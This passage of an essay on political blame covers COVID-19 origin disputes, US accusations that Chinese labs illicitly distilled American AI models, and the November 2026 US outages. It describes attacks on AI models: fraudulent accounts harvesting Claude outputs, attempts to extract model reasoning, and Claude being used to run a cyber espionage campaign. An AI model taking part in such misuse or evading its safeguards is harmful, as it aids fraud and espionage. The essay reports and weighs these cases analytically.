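In a Pew Research Center survey in the summer of 2020, 78 percent of Americans said that the Chinese government's early handling of the outbreak deserved a great deal or a fair amount of blame for the virus's global spread. Half wanted to hold China responsible even if relations suffered, so more than a third of those who blamed Beijing did not favor a confrontation over it.

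*Who is to blame for COVID-19?* used interviews and questionnaires to study how Americans explained the pandemic. Right-leaning and nonpolitical participants more often blamed the Chinese government, Chinese people or Chinese markets, while left-leaning participants more often blamed capitalism and inequality. Distrust of powerful institutions, including the US and Chinese governments and the WHO, was common across the groups.

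It is harder to say how much of this came from politicians' accusations. In the "Chinese virus" experiment, Trump's label did not make people blame the Chinese government more. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans with an unfavorable view of China rose from 47 percent in 2018 to 60 percent in 2019, 66 percent in March 2020 and 73 percent that summer, so half of the increase came before the pandemic. The people who distrusted China most were probably also the most likely to blame it and to support tougher policies, so a correlation between blame and support for those policies does not show that one caused the other.

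Beijing's efforts worked better at home than abroad, according to Loh and Loke, who cover the period up to mid-2021. Besides making accusations, the government presented itself as a victim and sent medical supplies and vaccines overseas. Its citizens could also see that far fewer people were dying in China than in the United States, and censorship kept much of the criticism from them. The finding therefore does not show how much support came from blaming America. Loh and Loke also warn that censorship makes it difficult to know what people in countries that practice it believe.

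### What the dispute cost

The United States and China worked together against Ebola in Africa in 2014, and Christensen saw similar opportunities in 2020 to develop vaccines, share what doctors had learned and help poorer countries. He also lists reasons relations were already bad, including the trade war, Hong Kong, the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang and naval activity off China's coast. Much of the hostility in the following years would have occurred even without the pandemic.

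The accusations therefore did their clearest damage on issues that only the pandemic raised. In March 2020, the UN secretary-general asked warring parties everywhere to stop fighting so that health workers could reach people. The Security Council did not endorse the ceasefire until July 1. The United States first wanted the resolution to mention where the virus came from, then refused to accept the reference to the WHO that China wanted. The final text did not mention the WHO. Without the quarrel over blame, the two governments would have had little to disagree about in the resolution. But passing it sooner might not have saved many lives, because most armed groups ignored it.

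Research links also suffered. In late April 2020, the US National Institutes of Health ended a grant that supported work on bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory at the center of American suspicions. This weakened one of the few connections through which American scientists might have learned what the laboratory had been doing, although people who suspected it could reasonably approve of the decision. Christensen notes that the US mission in China already had fewer health experts than under previous administrations, but also that some American and Chinese scientists kept collaborating on the virus despite their governments.

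The accusations' effect on the search for the virus's origin is the hardest to judge. A joint team of WHO-appointed and Chinese scientists visited sites in Wuhan in early 2021 and called a laboratory leak "extremely unlikely". The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the team had not examined that possibility thoroughly enough and had struggled to get raw data. That July, the WHO proposed a second phase that included laboratory audits, and China refused.

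American accusations gave Chinese officials a reason to call any inquiry political. They may also have hardened China's position in later talks on a pandemic treaty, where it wanted protection against being stigmatized, according to *China and the WHO pandemic treaty*. But China's secrecy began before the accusations. Officials in Wuhan were silencing doctors while Trump was praising China's transparency, and China had also withheld information during the SARS outbreak of 2002–03. The accusations probably made it easier for Beijing to refuse an inquiry it would have resisted anyway.

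Australia's experience suggests that Beijing objected to outside investigation itself, not only to Trump's language. Australia called for an independent inquiry without first accusing China of causing the pandemic. Loh and Loke describe how China's ambassador responded by suggesting that Australian wine and beef exports could suffer. China restricted some Australian beef within weeks and later put heavy tariffs on the wine, though other disputes between the two countries may have contributed.

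### Where the virus came from

Scientists have two main explanations for how the pandemic began. The virus may have passed to people from an infected animal, probably at or near the Huanan market, or it may have escaped from a laboratory by accident.

The evidence for a market origin is that many of the earliest known patients lived or worked near the market, and that the swabs that tested positive were concentrated where traders sold live wild animals. Some of these swabs also contained genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and an infected person could have brought the virus there.

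The case for a laboratory accident is more circumstantial. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe* describes a May 2020 report by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American government research center. The report concluded that the Wuhan institute had everything needed for an accidental release of a modified coronavirus: related viruses, a method for altering them, experiments with human cell receptors, and safety failures. These conditions are not evidence that an accident happened, and nobody has shown that the institute had the virus before the outbreak. Livermore's analysts gave equal weight to a natural origin, the escape of a natural virus, and the escape of a modified one.

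American agencies have disagreed ever since. They attach "low confidence" to a judgment when their information is thin, doubtful or fragmented. An agency that reports "low confidence in a laboratory leak" therefore thinks a leak is the more likely explanation but has only weak evidence for it.

| Date | Who | More likely origin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council | Animal | Low |
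| 2021 | FBI | Laboratory | Moderate |
| 2023 | Department of Energy | Laboratory | Low |
| January 2025 | CIA | Laboratory | Low |

The 2021 figures come from the Washington Examiner's *Intelligence community releases spy agency's 'case' for Wuhan lab leak COVID-19 hypothesis*. Four agencies and the council still favored an animal origin in 2023, according to The Washington Times (2023). The 2021 assessment found that the virus was not a biological weapon and that Chinese officials had not known about it before the outbreak. So even if the virus escaped from a laboratory, China did not attack anyone with it. It is still fair to criticize Beijing for the early cover-up, whichever explanation is right.

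The WHO's scientific advisory group on the origins of new diseases reported in June 2025 that the available evidence favored an animal origin. The group could neither investigate nor exclude a laboratory accident, because China had not provided the information it requested, including hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients. The group's conclusion is a reasonable summary of the published science. China's refusal is poor evidence of a leak, since an outbreak caused by the country's wild animal trade would also embarrass the government.

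Both governments had by then published their own accounts of the virus's origin. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025), published in April, presented the laboratory explanation as the "true origins" of the disease. Less than two weeks later, the Chinese government issued a white paper suggesting that the virus might have been circulating in the United States before the outbreak in Wuhan. Neither document settled the question. Both accusers have faced little risk of refutation throughout, because the evidence that could prove them wrong is missing, and China controls much of it.

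In June 2026 the American accusation turned toward Anthony Fauci, the former head of the US infectious disease institute. The director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released nearly 400 pages of records with a statement, ODNI's *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, which accused him of manipulating intelligence assessments and lying to Congress. A summary in ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026) said that research in Wuhan was "widely viewed" as the source of a leak. The Statesman's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified COVID-19 files alleging Fauci shaped virus-origin assessments* noted that the intelligence agencies remained divided.

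According to Lawfare, the records show that Fauci attended an expert meeting in February 2020, received an intelligence briefing in June 2021 and recommended scientists for the agencies to consult, but not that he steered an assessment. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that has spent years seeking records about a possible lab leak, also found that Gabbard's statement went further than the documents. In a March 2020 email, an analyst urged colleagues to set "a very high threshold" before concluding that the virus came from laboratory manipulation.

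CIA officer James Erdman told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that the agency had obstructed a review of the virus's origin. According to U.S. Right to Know, he also testified that between 2021 and 2023 CIA analysts repeatedly judged a leak the more likely explanation, and that managers altered or buried their findings. If he is right, the agency's officially neutral position in those years did not reflect its own analysts' views. The CIA dismissed his testimony as political theater, and Erdman acknowledged finding no explicit evidence of a coordinated cover-up.

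Other writers think the question is nearly settled in favor of an animal origin. Zeteo (2026) argues that the evidence points to animals sold at the Huanan market and is not consistent with a lab leak. The WHO's advisers did not go that far, because they could not rule out a leak.

In 2020, Republicans used the laboratory explanation against Beijing while Trump was under pressure over American deaths. In 2026, his administration used it mainly against Anthony Fauci, a retired American official. At a Senate hearing that July, Republicans pressed Fauci about research funding in Wuhan, Democrats accused the committee of a vendetta, and Fauci refused to answer questions, according to The Star's *Fauci refuses to answer questions at heated US Senate hearing* (2026).

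## AI companies and agencies that publicly accuse foreign actors

In 2025 and 2026, American AI companies, and later American security agencies, said that Chinese hackers and laboratories had misused American AI models. Much of the evidence is in records that only the companies and their partners can see, whereas in the dispute over COVID-19, the accused government held much of the evidence that could have settled the matter. The AI accusations did not follow a disaster, but they show how a company behaves when it is the victim, the main witness and the investigator.

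### Ordinary and illicit distillation

Most of the accusations concern distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger "teacher" model many questions and trains a "student" model to produce similar answers. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are especially useful because the student can learn the method as well as the result. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a legitimate method that leading AI companies routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

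Anthropic, the developer of Claude, calls distillation illicit when it is a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model's capabilities without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), such campaigns usually depend on fraud. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories it accuses mostly go through resellers, which open accounts with false identities, stolen credit cards and stolen access keys.

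A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), whose title means roughly "The founders of China's AI models are politically foolish", objects that Anthropic has packed separate complaints into the phrase "distillation attack":

- breach of contract, because the laboratories broke the terms of service
- fraud, because they used fake accounts
- sending users' requests abroad without telling them

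The commentary suggests that Anthropic may want American law to forbid training one model on another's outputs. It adds that powerful AI companies defend training on other people's work as fair learning when they need it, but object when others learn from theirs. This is a reasonable reply to the complaint about copying, but it doesn't excuse stolen credit cards.

### The accusations in order

In November 2025, Anthropic said it had detected a cyber espionage operation in September by a "Chinese state-sponsored group", which it labeled GTG-1002 (*Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). The group had used Claude to run much of the operation.

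The distillation accusations followed in February 2026. According to the law and policy site Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that employees of China's DeepSeek had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs. On February 23, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000, or less than 1 percent, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

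The White House joined in on April 23, when Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation in a memo (PBS, 2026). A day earlier, a House committee had advanced a bill that would create a public list of those responsible and authorize sanctions against them (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, 2026). In June, Anthropic accused the Chinese technology company Alibaba of distillation through a further 28.8 million exchanges (Lawfare, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*).

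On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint warning about the practice, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness".

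Two days later, Anthropic accused seven laboratories and gave figures for five of them.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

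The totals cover different periods, so they don't reliably show which laboratory was most active. DeepSeek's total works out to about 860,000 exchanges a day, and Moonshot's to about 250,000. Anthropic also said that SenseTime had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax had set up a reseller through a shell company.

The report's most surprising claim is that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some requests from customers to Claude without telling those customers. Moonshot then presented Claude's answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. Over one ten-day period, Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot.

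### What outsiders can check

Each accuser published a description of what had happened and kept back most of what would prove it.

| Accusation | Published | Withheld | Claim about the Chinese state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | An account of the operation | Technical traces such as network addresses | It sponsored the group |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | A description of DeepSeek's conduct | Access records | Accused a company's employees |
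| Anthropic, February 2026 | Counts, methods and an approximate prompt | Account records and the names of staff it traced | Accused companies, and warned that their models could serve China's military |
| White House, April 2026 | A description of the tactics | The information behind the charge | Accused entities based mainly in China |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026 | Names of companies and models, and tactics | The evidence on the companies and on government awareness | It was "likely" aware |
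| Anthropic, September 2026 | Counts, methods and examples of forwarded data | Account records | Accused companies, without saying Beijing ordered the campaigns |

In February, Anthropic explained how it had identified the laboratories. It matched IP addresses, shared payment methods and request metadata, and other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. These methods are sensible, but readers have to trust that Anthropic applied them correctly. Its September report listed web domains and a network address linked to a group of fake dating apps, but nothing comparable for the distillation campaigns. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding those details, since they would show the laboratories how it had detected them.

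The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and R1 came out in early 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models and given the wrong dates. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and use. These mistakes don't show that either company is innocent, but they suggest that the agencies drafted the advisory carelessly, and the agencies published little else by which to judge their work.

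Five companies appear in both September documents, but this may not be independent confirmation, because the two documents could rest partly on the same records. Anthropic shares intelligence with the authorities, and the White House promised in April to share its own with AI companies, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*.

### From a company to a government

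A company can break the rules without its government ordering it or even knowing. The agencies claimed only that Beijing was likely aware. American intelligence analysts normally use "likely" for a probability of about 55 to 80 percent, so if the agencies followed that convention, they left considerable room for doubt. Beijing could also have been aware without being involved, since any Chinese official who followed the news knew about the allegations after Anthropic's announcement in February.

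Some of Anthropic's evidence counts against close state direction. Moonshot forwarded requests that included footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu, including cameras outside military facilities. Anthropic thought the user was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. DeepSeek forwarded work on a Chinese police system. A government directing these operations would have been very unlikely to let such material reach an American company. The government could still have known about distillation in general without knowing about the forwarding.

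Public discussion soon stopped distinguishing Chinese companies from China. The Next Web described the April memo as the White House accusing China. On the day of the September advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Texas that "the Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", according to Newsday's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

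The espionage case is different because Anthropic accused a state-sponsored group from the start. But in a September 2026 report, it described the same campaign as "suspected state-sponsored", which may just be loose wording in a summary. Anthropic also warned in that report that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind a cyberattack, because AI lets lone operators do what once took a skilled team. A "highly sophisticated" attack is therefore weaker evidence of state involvement than it used to be.

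### Beijing's replies

Two Chinese ministries responded to the advisory the next day. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning urged the United States to honor the consensus between the two countries' leaders and stop smearing China with unfounded accusations, according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). She said the two countries, both major AI powers, should cooperate more. She attributed China's progress to self-reliance and independent scientific advances, and said it had also benefited from open cooperation.

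The Commerce Ministry was harsher. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, reported its spokesperson's main points for the *Global Times*:

- The allegations were groundless and lacked a legal basis.
- The advisory was further evidence of American technological hegemony, the pursuit of a monopoly over computing power and attempts to suppress competition.
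- Distillation is a common and neutral technique that developers around the world use, including American ones.
- Calling it an attack reflects American anxiety and a double standard.
- China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies.

The ministry had also claimed in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Chen and Li give no examples. Many Chinese models are free to download, so a company could distill one without deceiving anyone.

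Chen and Li are right that the advisory did not include the evidence behind its charges. But in their replies, as state media reported them, the ministries defended distillation and did not answer the allegations about fake accounts and resellers. They could not have addressed the claim that users' data was forwarded, because Anthropic published it a day later.

Despite the dispute, the two governments agreed at a summit in Washington about two weeks after the advisory to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' wording, which covers risks, benefits and incidents but not distillation. The summit left competition over technology unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026).

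Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the US and China would keep competing on AI but had to work together to reduce risks. The planned dialogue would include sharing methods for testing AI systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, he said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

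### How much distillation explains Chinese progress

The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the accused companies' model development. In February, Anthropic said more cautiously that Chinese advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Just Security concludes that engineering alone did not produce China's apparent gains in efficiency, which leaves open how much engineering contributed. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

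The agencies inferred its importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But a laboratory's great effort to collect data shows only that it thinks the data is valuable. The number of exchanges doesn't establish importance either, because one exchange might contain a long solution to a hard programming problem while another might add nothing new. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

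To properly measure how much distillation improved a model, researchers would compare two versions of it, one trained with the distilled data and one without. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the laboratories had collected. That makes a large effect plausible, but it does not show how much Alibaba's or Moonshot's models improved.

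Bessent's claim that distillers can never get ahead is less convincing because laboratories can add their own research to what they copy. A model trained only to imitate another will usually struggle to overtake it, but Anthropic's report describes Alibaba also working on new model designs, with help from Claude. Distillation could have saved Chinese companies many months of work without being the main reason for their progress, although nobody has published evidence that would let an outsider estimate how many months.

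### What the accusers gain

Anthropic supports restricting exports of advanced chips to China, and its February announcement used the accusations to defend that policy. Critics of the restrictions point to strong Chinese models as proof that they don't work. Anthropic replied that those models depended partly on American ones, and that distilling at scale requires advanced chips. This argument is only partly convincing, because a laboratory that obtains capabilities through fake accounts has found a way around the restrictions, which is at least as good a reason to check customers' identities as to tighten chip exports.

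The American government has a similar motive. If Chinese companies are catching up because they copy, officials have less to explain about their own policies. Blaming copying for that reason would be externalizing blame even if every allegation were true. The center on AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai sees the accusations as a new round of technology controls and a sign of American unease about China's progress, especially its open models.

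The accusations also help American companies compete. Newsday reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has been gaining popularity in the United States, where some see Chinese models as cheaper and more efficient alternatives. A business that hears that Moonshot forwarded its customers' data may well choose another supplier, and sanctions would hurt the accused companies further.

An accusation can also draw attention away from the accuser's own failures. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through just over 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A customer might reasonably ask why Anthropic did not stop it sooner. The agencies also say that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, so the American companies earned money from some of the access they complained about. Foreign attackers are also a more comfortable subject for AI companies than their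 own agents' unintended intrusions, although nothing suggests that the companies timed their accusations to avoid that subject.

However, Anthropic's September report contains disclosures that a company concerned only with looking good would mostly have left out. The report describes Russian espionage, data theft and a dating fraud, all carried out with Claude, and in it Anthropic admits that some attempts to extract the model's reasoning succeeded.

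AI companies have other reasons to make their accusations at least somewhat accurate. A false charge could lead to a lawsuit or lose the company the trust of security researchers. Other AI companies and cloud providers can see parts of the same traffic, so they might notice a serious error. But a false charge is still unlikely to be refuted, because the accused laboratories, like an accused state, would have to open their own records to clear themselves.

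Disclosure can also be useful whatever its motive. Anthropic's report warned users of Chinese models that their data might have gone to a company they had never dealt with. The agencies told other AI companies which signs to look for, such as new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits. They also advised subtly altering answers to suspected distillers, which could harm honest customers if the suspicion is wrong. None of these warnings required a finding about the Chinese government.

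### How a company differs from a leader

An AI company that accuses a foreign rival wants customers, investors and favorable laws rather than votes. Like a political leader, it can choose a target that has little power over it. Anthropic, for example, has few sales in China to lose.

A company also knows more at the start than a leader does, because it can search its own records within hours, while a leader has to wait for engineers or intelligence agencies. But if the company's own mistake helped cause the harm, the people who hold the evidence have a reason to prefer another explanation. The U.S. Navy was in that position after the explosion on the *Maine*, but later investigators could still examine the wreck. A company can delete its logs, and outsiders may need a court order or a legal investigation to see them.

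A company can ban accounts and improve its defenses, but only a government can impose sanctions or restrict trade. This gives the company a reason to describe harm to its business as a threat to national security. Once a government repeats the accusation, the consequences can spread well beyond the two companies. Beijing, for example, directed its threat of countermeasures at Washington rather than Anthropic.

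## When leaders choose not to blame a rival

Leaders sometimes choose not to blame a rival, even when much of the public already suspects that rival. In November 2026, a series of outages grounded flights and disrupted banks across the United States. Many Americans suspected an attack, but President Trump's officials insisted for days that there had not been one.

Restraint here means not publicly accusing a rival when the charge would be believable and might help the leader at home. This applies whether the leader thinks the rival is guilty, thinks it is innocent or doesn't know. A leader who doesn't blame a foreign state for a flood is not showing restraint, because few people would believe the charge.

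### Three forms of restraint

In the January blackout, the leader could hold back in any of these ways:

- say nothing about the hostile state, in public or in private
- send an envoy to tell its government, in confidence, that engineers have found its hackers' code
- announce that it had nothing to do with the blackout

A private accusation lets the hostile state stop without public humiliation, and the leader can still accuse it publicly later. In September 2016, President Barack Obama privately warned Vladimir Putin about Russian hacking during the American election campaign. His government accused Russia publicly a month later.

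Publicly clearing the rival is the riskiest way for a leader to avoid blaming it, in terms of domestic politics. The leader gives up an excuse, and will look naive or dishonest if investigators later find that the rival was responsible.

Researchers probably undercount all three. News reports don't cover a leader's silence, and a private accusation may stay secret until someone leaks it or an archive opens. Newspapers do report it when a leader clears a rival, but people soon forget because no dispute follows. Researchers can collect hundreds of accusations from news reports, but they have no matching list of occasions when a leader could have accused a rival and didn't. Without that list, nobody can say how often leaders accuse a rival when they have the chance.

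### Reasons to hold back

The most obvious reason not to blame a rival is fear of escalation. The rival may retaliate, and voters who hear that a foreign state attacked them may want more punishment than the leader wants to inflict. A leader may also have no good response. For example, if the rival supplies most of the country's winter gas, any serious sanction could leave more homes cold. Announcing an attack and then doing little would make the leader look weak.

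Leaders sometimes avoid blaming a rival because they need its help, for example when its factories make the only spare transformers that fit the grid. They may also hold back to protect an upcoming summit or a deal on another issue. A leader who holds back only because of a summit should be freer to make the accusation once it is over.

Proving an accusation can also expose intelligence sources. If a leader publishes messages intercepted from a rival's hackers, the rival will learn that someone was reading them and change its codes. The leader could withhold the proof, but fewer people would believe the accusation.

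Leaders are also likely to hold back when a false accusation would probably be exposed soon, or when they have a convincing domestic explanation. These conditions often occur together. For example, a burned-out transformer can explain a blackout and disprove the claim that a rival caused it. But a leader can fear being proved wrong without having another explanation to offer.

If a government can use its control of the media to limit coverage of a crisis, it has less need to blame someone. If it can quiet nationalists, as Beijing did in 2001, it also faces less pressure to do so. But the same control makes a false accusation safer. Media control therefore gives leaders more freedom to choose whether to blame a rival, but it doesn't help predict their choice.

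### Governments that hide what a rival did

The political scientist Austin Carson found that governments sometimes help conceal a rival's attacks on their forces. One of the main cases in his book *Secret Wars* (2018) is the Korean War, in which Soviet pilots secretly flew against American aircraft from November 1950. They wore Chinese uniforms and had orders to stay away from the front line, where the enemy might capture them. American intelligence heard them speaking Russian over the radio.

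The Truman and Eisenhower administrations could have announced that Soviet pilots were killing Americans in Korea, but both kept quiet. Carson argues that they feared public pressure for a wider war. Moscow also wanted to limit the fighting, so the two enemies in effect cooperated to keep the Soviet role secret.

The American government knew who was flying the planes, so the cause was not in doubt. But the case shows that a government can be nearly certain of a rival's role and say nothing, so silence is weak evidence that the rival is innocent. Secrecy also works only if nobody else exposes it. In the January blackout, a private security company might find the hackers' code and publish it, which would make the leader's silence look like a cover-up.

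### When governments name hackers

Working out who carried out a cyberattack and deciding whether to tell the public are separate steps. In *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (2021), Florian Egloff and Max Smeets offer a framework to guide the second step. They argue that a government needs to understand the attack and the attacker, and also consider its wider foreign relations, its allies' positions and the law, so naming the attacker is not always the right choice. They do not measure which consideration usually decides the matter.

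In *Rethinking Secrecy in Cyberspace* (2018), Michael Poznansky and Evan Perkoski ask why hackers claim credit for attacks they could have kept anonymous. They argue that states mostly claim credit in private, to coerce the victim. The victim's government may then know exactly who attacked it, and if it stays silent, people outside the two governments may never learn that it knows.

In 2015, hackers stole the records of more than 20 million people from the US government's personnel agency. The Washington Post reported that the Obama administration decided not to blame China publicly, partly because it did not want to reveal its evidence. President Xi's planned visit to Washington that September may have been another reason. The director of national intelligence, however, had already publicly called China the leading suspect.

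*Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), by Allison Carnegie and Carson, uses statistics, interviews and archives to study when governments disclose other countries' violations of international rules. Governments were more willing to share sensitive information with international organizations that could keep it confidential. This suggests that fear of exposing sources discourages disclosure, although the study covers matters such as nuclear weapons and war crimes, not sudden national crises.

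### The American outages of November 2026

The outages came at a nervous time. *FAA telecom problems that triggered the ground stop were so alarming* (Ma, 2026) recounts that October had so many cyberattacks that people called it "Black October", and that hackers had spoiled food at American military bases by warming the freezers. According to a Nextgov headline that month, officials suspected Iran of the freezer attacks. Iran had also threatened cyberattacks in retaliation for the American war against it.

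| Date | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| November 12 | Microsoft's email and other services | An earlier upgrade to network capacity |
| November 13 | Air traffic control communications, which stopped departures nationwide for about four and a half hours | Equipment that a contractor was installing |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase's banking services | A software bug |
| November 17 | An NSA network for classified messages | Maintenance |

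On the day of the Chase outage, researchers also discovered a real cyberattack on the web software company Optimizely. It affected the websites of 178 organizations, but nothing connected it to the outages, according to *MAGA questions Trump administration after wave of tech outages* (Matthews, 2026).

Some of the most vocal suspicion came from Trump's own side. The activist Laura Loomer said that leaders were lying about a coordinated cyberattack, but gave no evidence. Republican Senator Josh Hawley doubted that so many failures could be a coincidence. His colleague John Kennedy thought hackers had caused some of them, though he admitted he had no evidence of coordination. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said malicious activity was still possible and asked for a briefing.

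None of these people named a foreign state in the remarks that Matthews quotes. Among politicians, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, seems to have come closest. According to Common Dreams' *Ro Khanna Explains 'What’s Really Going On' With Series of Tech Outages* (2026), he linked the aviation and bank outages to security upgrades that followed the release of a Chinese AI model, GLM 5.3. With that explanation, he was not accusing China of an attack.

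Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that the FBI director, the director of national intelligence and the Defense Department joined a call about the air traffic failure because they feared another country had caused it. Officials found no online chatter about a hack, and the system recovered once technicians disconnected the site where the trouble began. "It wasn't a foreign actor," Duffy said on November 14. The recovery helped show where the problem started but was weaker evidence of its cause, since disconnecting a sabotaged router would also have helped.

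Four days later, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero" evidence tying the outages to rival nations, hackers or criminals, according to NPR's *Trump lands in China with key meetings with Xi and Putin* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee questioned other officials the same day. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified that they had not seen "an orchestrated attack by a foreign malign actor". The FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia, said its cyber teams had been involved from the first day and had found no malicious activity. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said he was "98 percent confident" that adversaries had not caused the outages.

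Mullin had been less reassuring on television, where he said, citing unnamed technology executives, that AI might have been responsible. Matishak (2026) writes in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* that such shifting explanations had undercut the administration's efforts to calm people.

Clayton's broader explanation was that organizations were updating their systems faster than before. Advances in computing help attackers find weaknesses, so defenders have to install more security fixes, or patches, which sometimes cause old equipment to fail. This fits the NSA outage, which Clayton attributed to patches for a flaw found using AI. It fits the air traffic failure less well, because the contractor was replacing copper lines with fiber optics. Microsoft and Chase did not mention security patches in their brief explanations. All four failures may have come from technical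 changes or faults, but the public evidence ties only the NSA outage to rushed patching.

### Why the administration cleared its rivals

Officials had something to gain from blaming an attacker. *The FAA's explanation is more terrifying than a cover-up* (Rahmanan, 2026) argued that a sophisticated attack would have been less alarming than the official account, in which routine maintenance was enough to stop the country's flights. But an attack would have raised questions about staff losses at CISA, the agency that helps defend American networks. It had lost nearly 1,000 employees, about a third of its staff, in the first half of 2025, according to *Evidence Is Growing That the Massive Tech Outages Are Trump’s Fault* (Tangermann, 2026). Elections were also less of a concern than in the January blackout, because the midterms had taken place nine days before the first outage.

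The administration still avoided blame in other ways. Trump played down the harm, saying "things like that happen", and said he did not take "any responsibility" for the grounded flights. Duffy blamed the contractor, L3Harris, and said investigators were examining whether it had done poor work or installed a faulty router. L3Harris was a believable culprit, and Duffy pointed out that it owned the old network.

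The summit is the main alternative explanation. Trump landed in Shenzhen on November 18, the day of the hearing, to meet Xi and Putin. He wanted to discuss nuclear weapons and the war in Ukraine, and a tariff deal with China was unfinished, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump's officials said he would not raise another dispute, over allegations that Nvidia's former chief executive had an affair with a Chinese spy. Beijing denied that the woman was a spy.

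But in September, the same administration's security agencies had accused Chinese companies of distillation about two weeks before Xi visited Washington for a summit. A wish to spare Xi and Putin also doesn't explain why officials cleared Iran. Duffy and Rubio ruled out foreign states in general, when they could have left Iran under suspicion.

The best explanation is that officials believed the technical accounts. They also had a domestic contractor to blame, and Microsoft, Chase and L3Harris all had records that could easily have exposed a false charge. The summit may have encouraged officials to repeat the denials so firmly. The case for its influence would be stronger if records showed that they had suspected a rival and kept quiet, but no such records have come to light.

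### Mumbai in 2008

India accused Pakistan after the Mumbai attacks, though its response is often described as restrained. In November 2008, ten gunmen from Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan, killed 166 people over three days. During the siege, Prime Minister Manmohan Singh blamed a group based outside India. In January 2009, India gave Pakistan a dossier of evidence, and Singh said that the gunmen must have had support from some official agencies there.

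India held back from military action. Shivshankar Menon, then its top diplomat, explains why in his memoir *Choices* (2016). He wanted visible retaliation at first but came to think the decision against it was right. A strike would have united Pakistanis behind their army and weakened a new civilian government that wanted better relations. It would also have led the world to see an attack on India as one more quarrel between two nuclear-armed neighbors. Destroying a few training camps would have achieved little.

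India could accuse Pakistan-based militants fairly safely because its police had captured one gunman alive and it had recordings of the attackers' phone calls with their handlers. It published some of the transcripts, so the need to protect sources did not stop it from making its case. The claim about official agencies was harder to prove, and Pakistan denied it.

Blaming a foreign group did not protect India's home minister, who resigned the day after the siege ended. But Singh's coalition won the general election the following spring, so voters evidently did not insist on a military response. A leader can therefore accuse a rival without using force, and many studies of conflict would record such a case as if nothing had happened.

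### Przewodów in 2022

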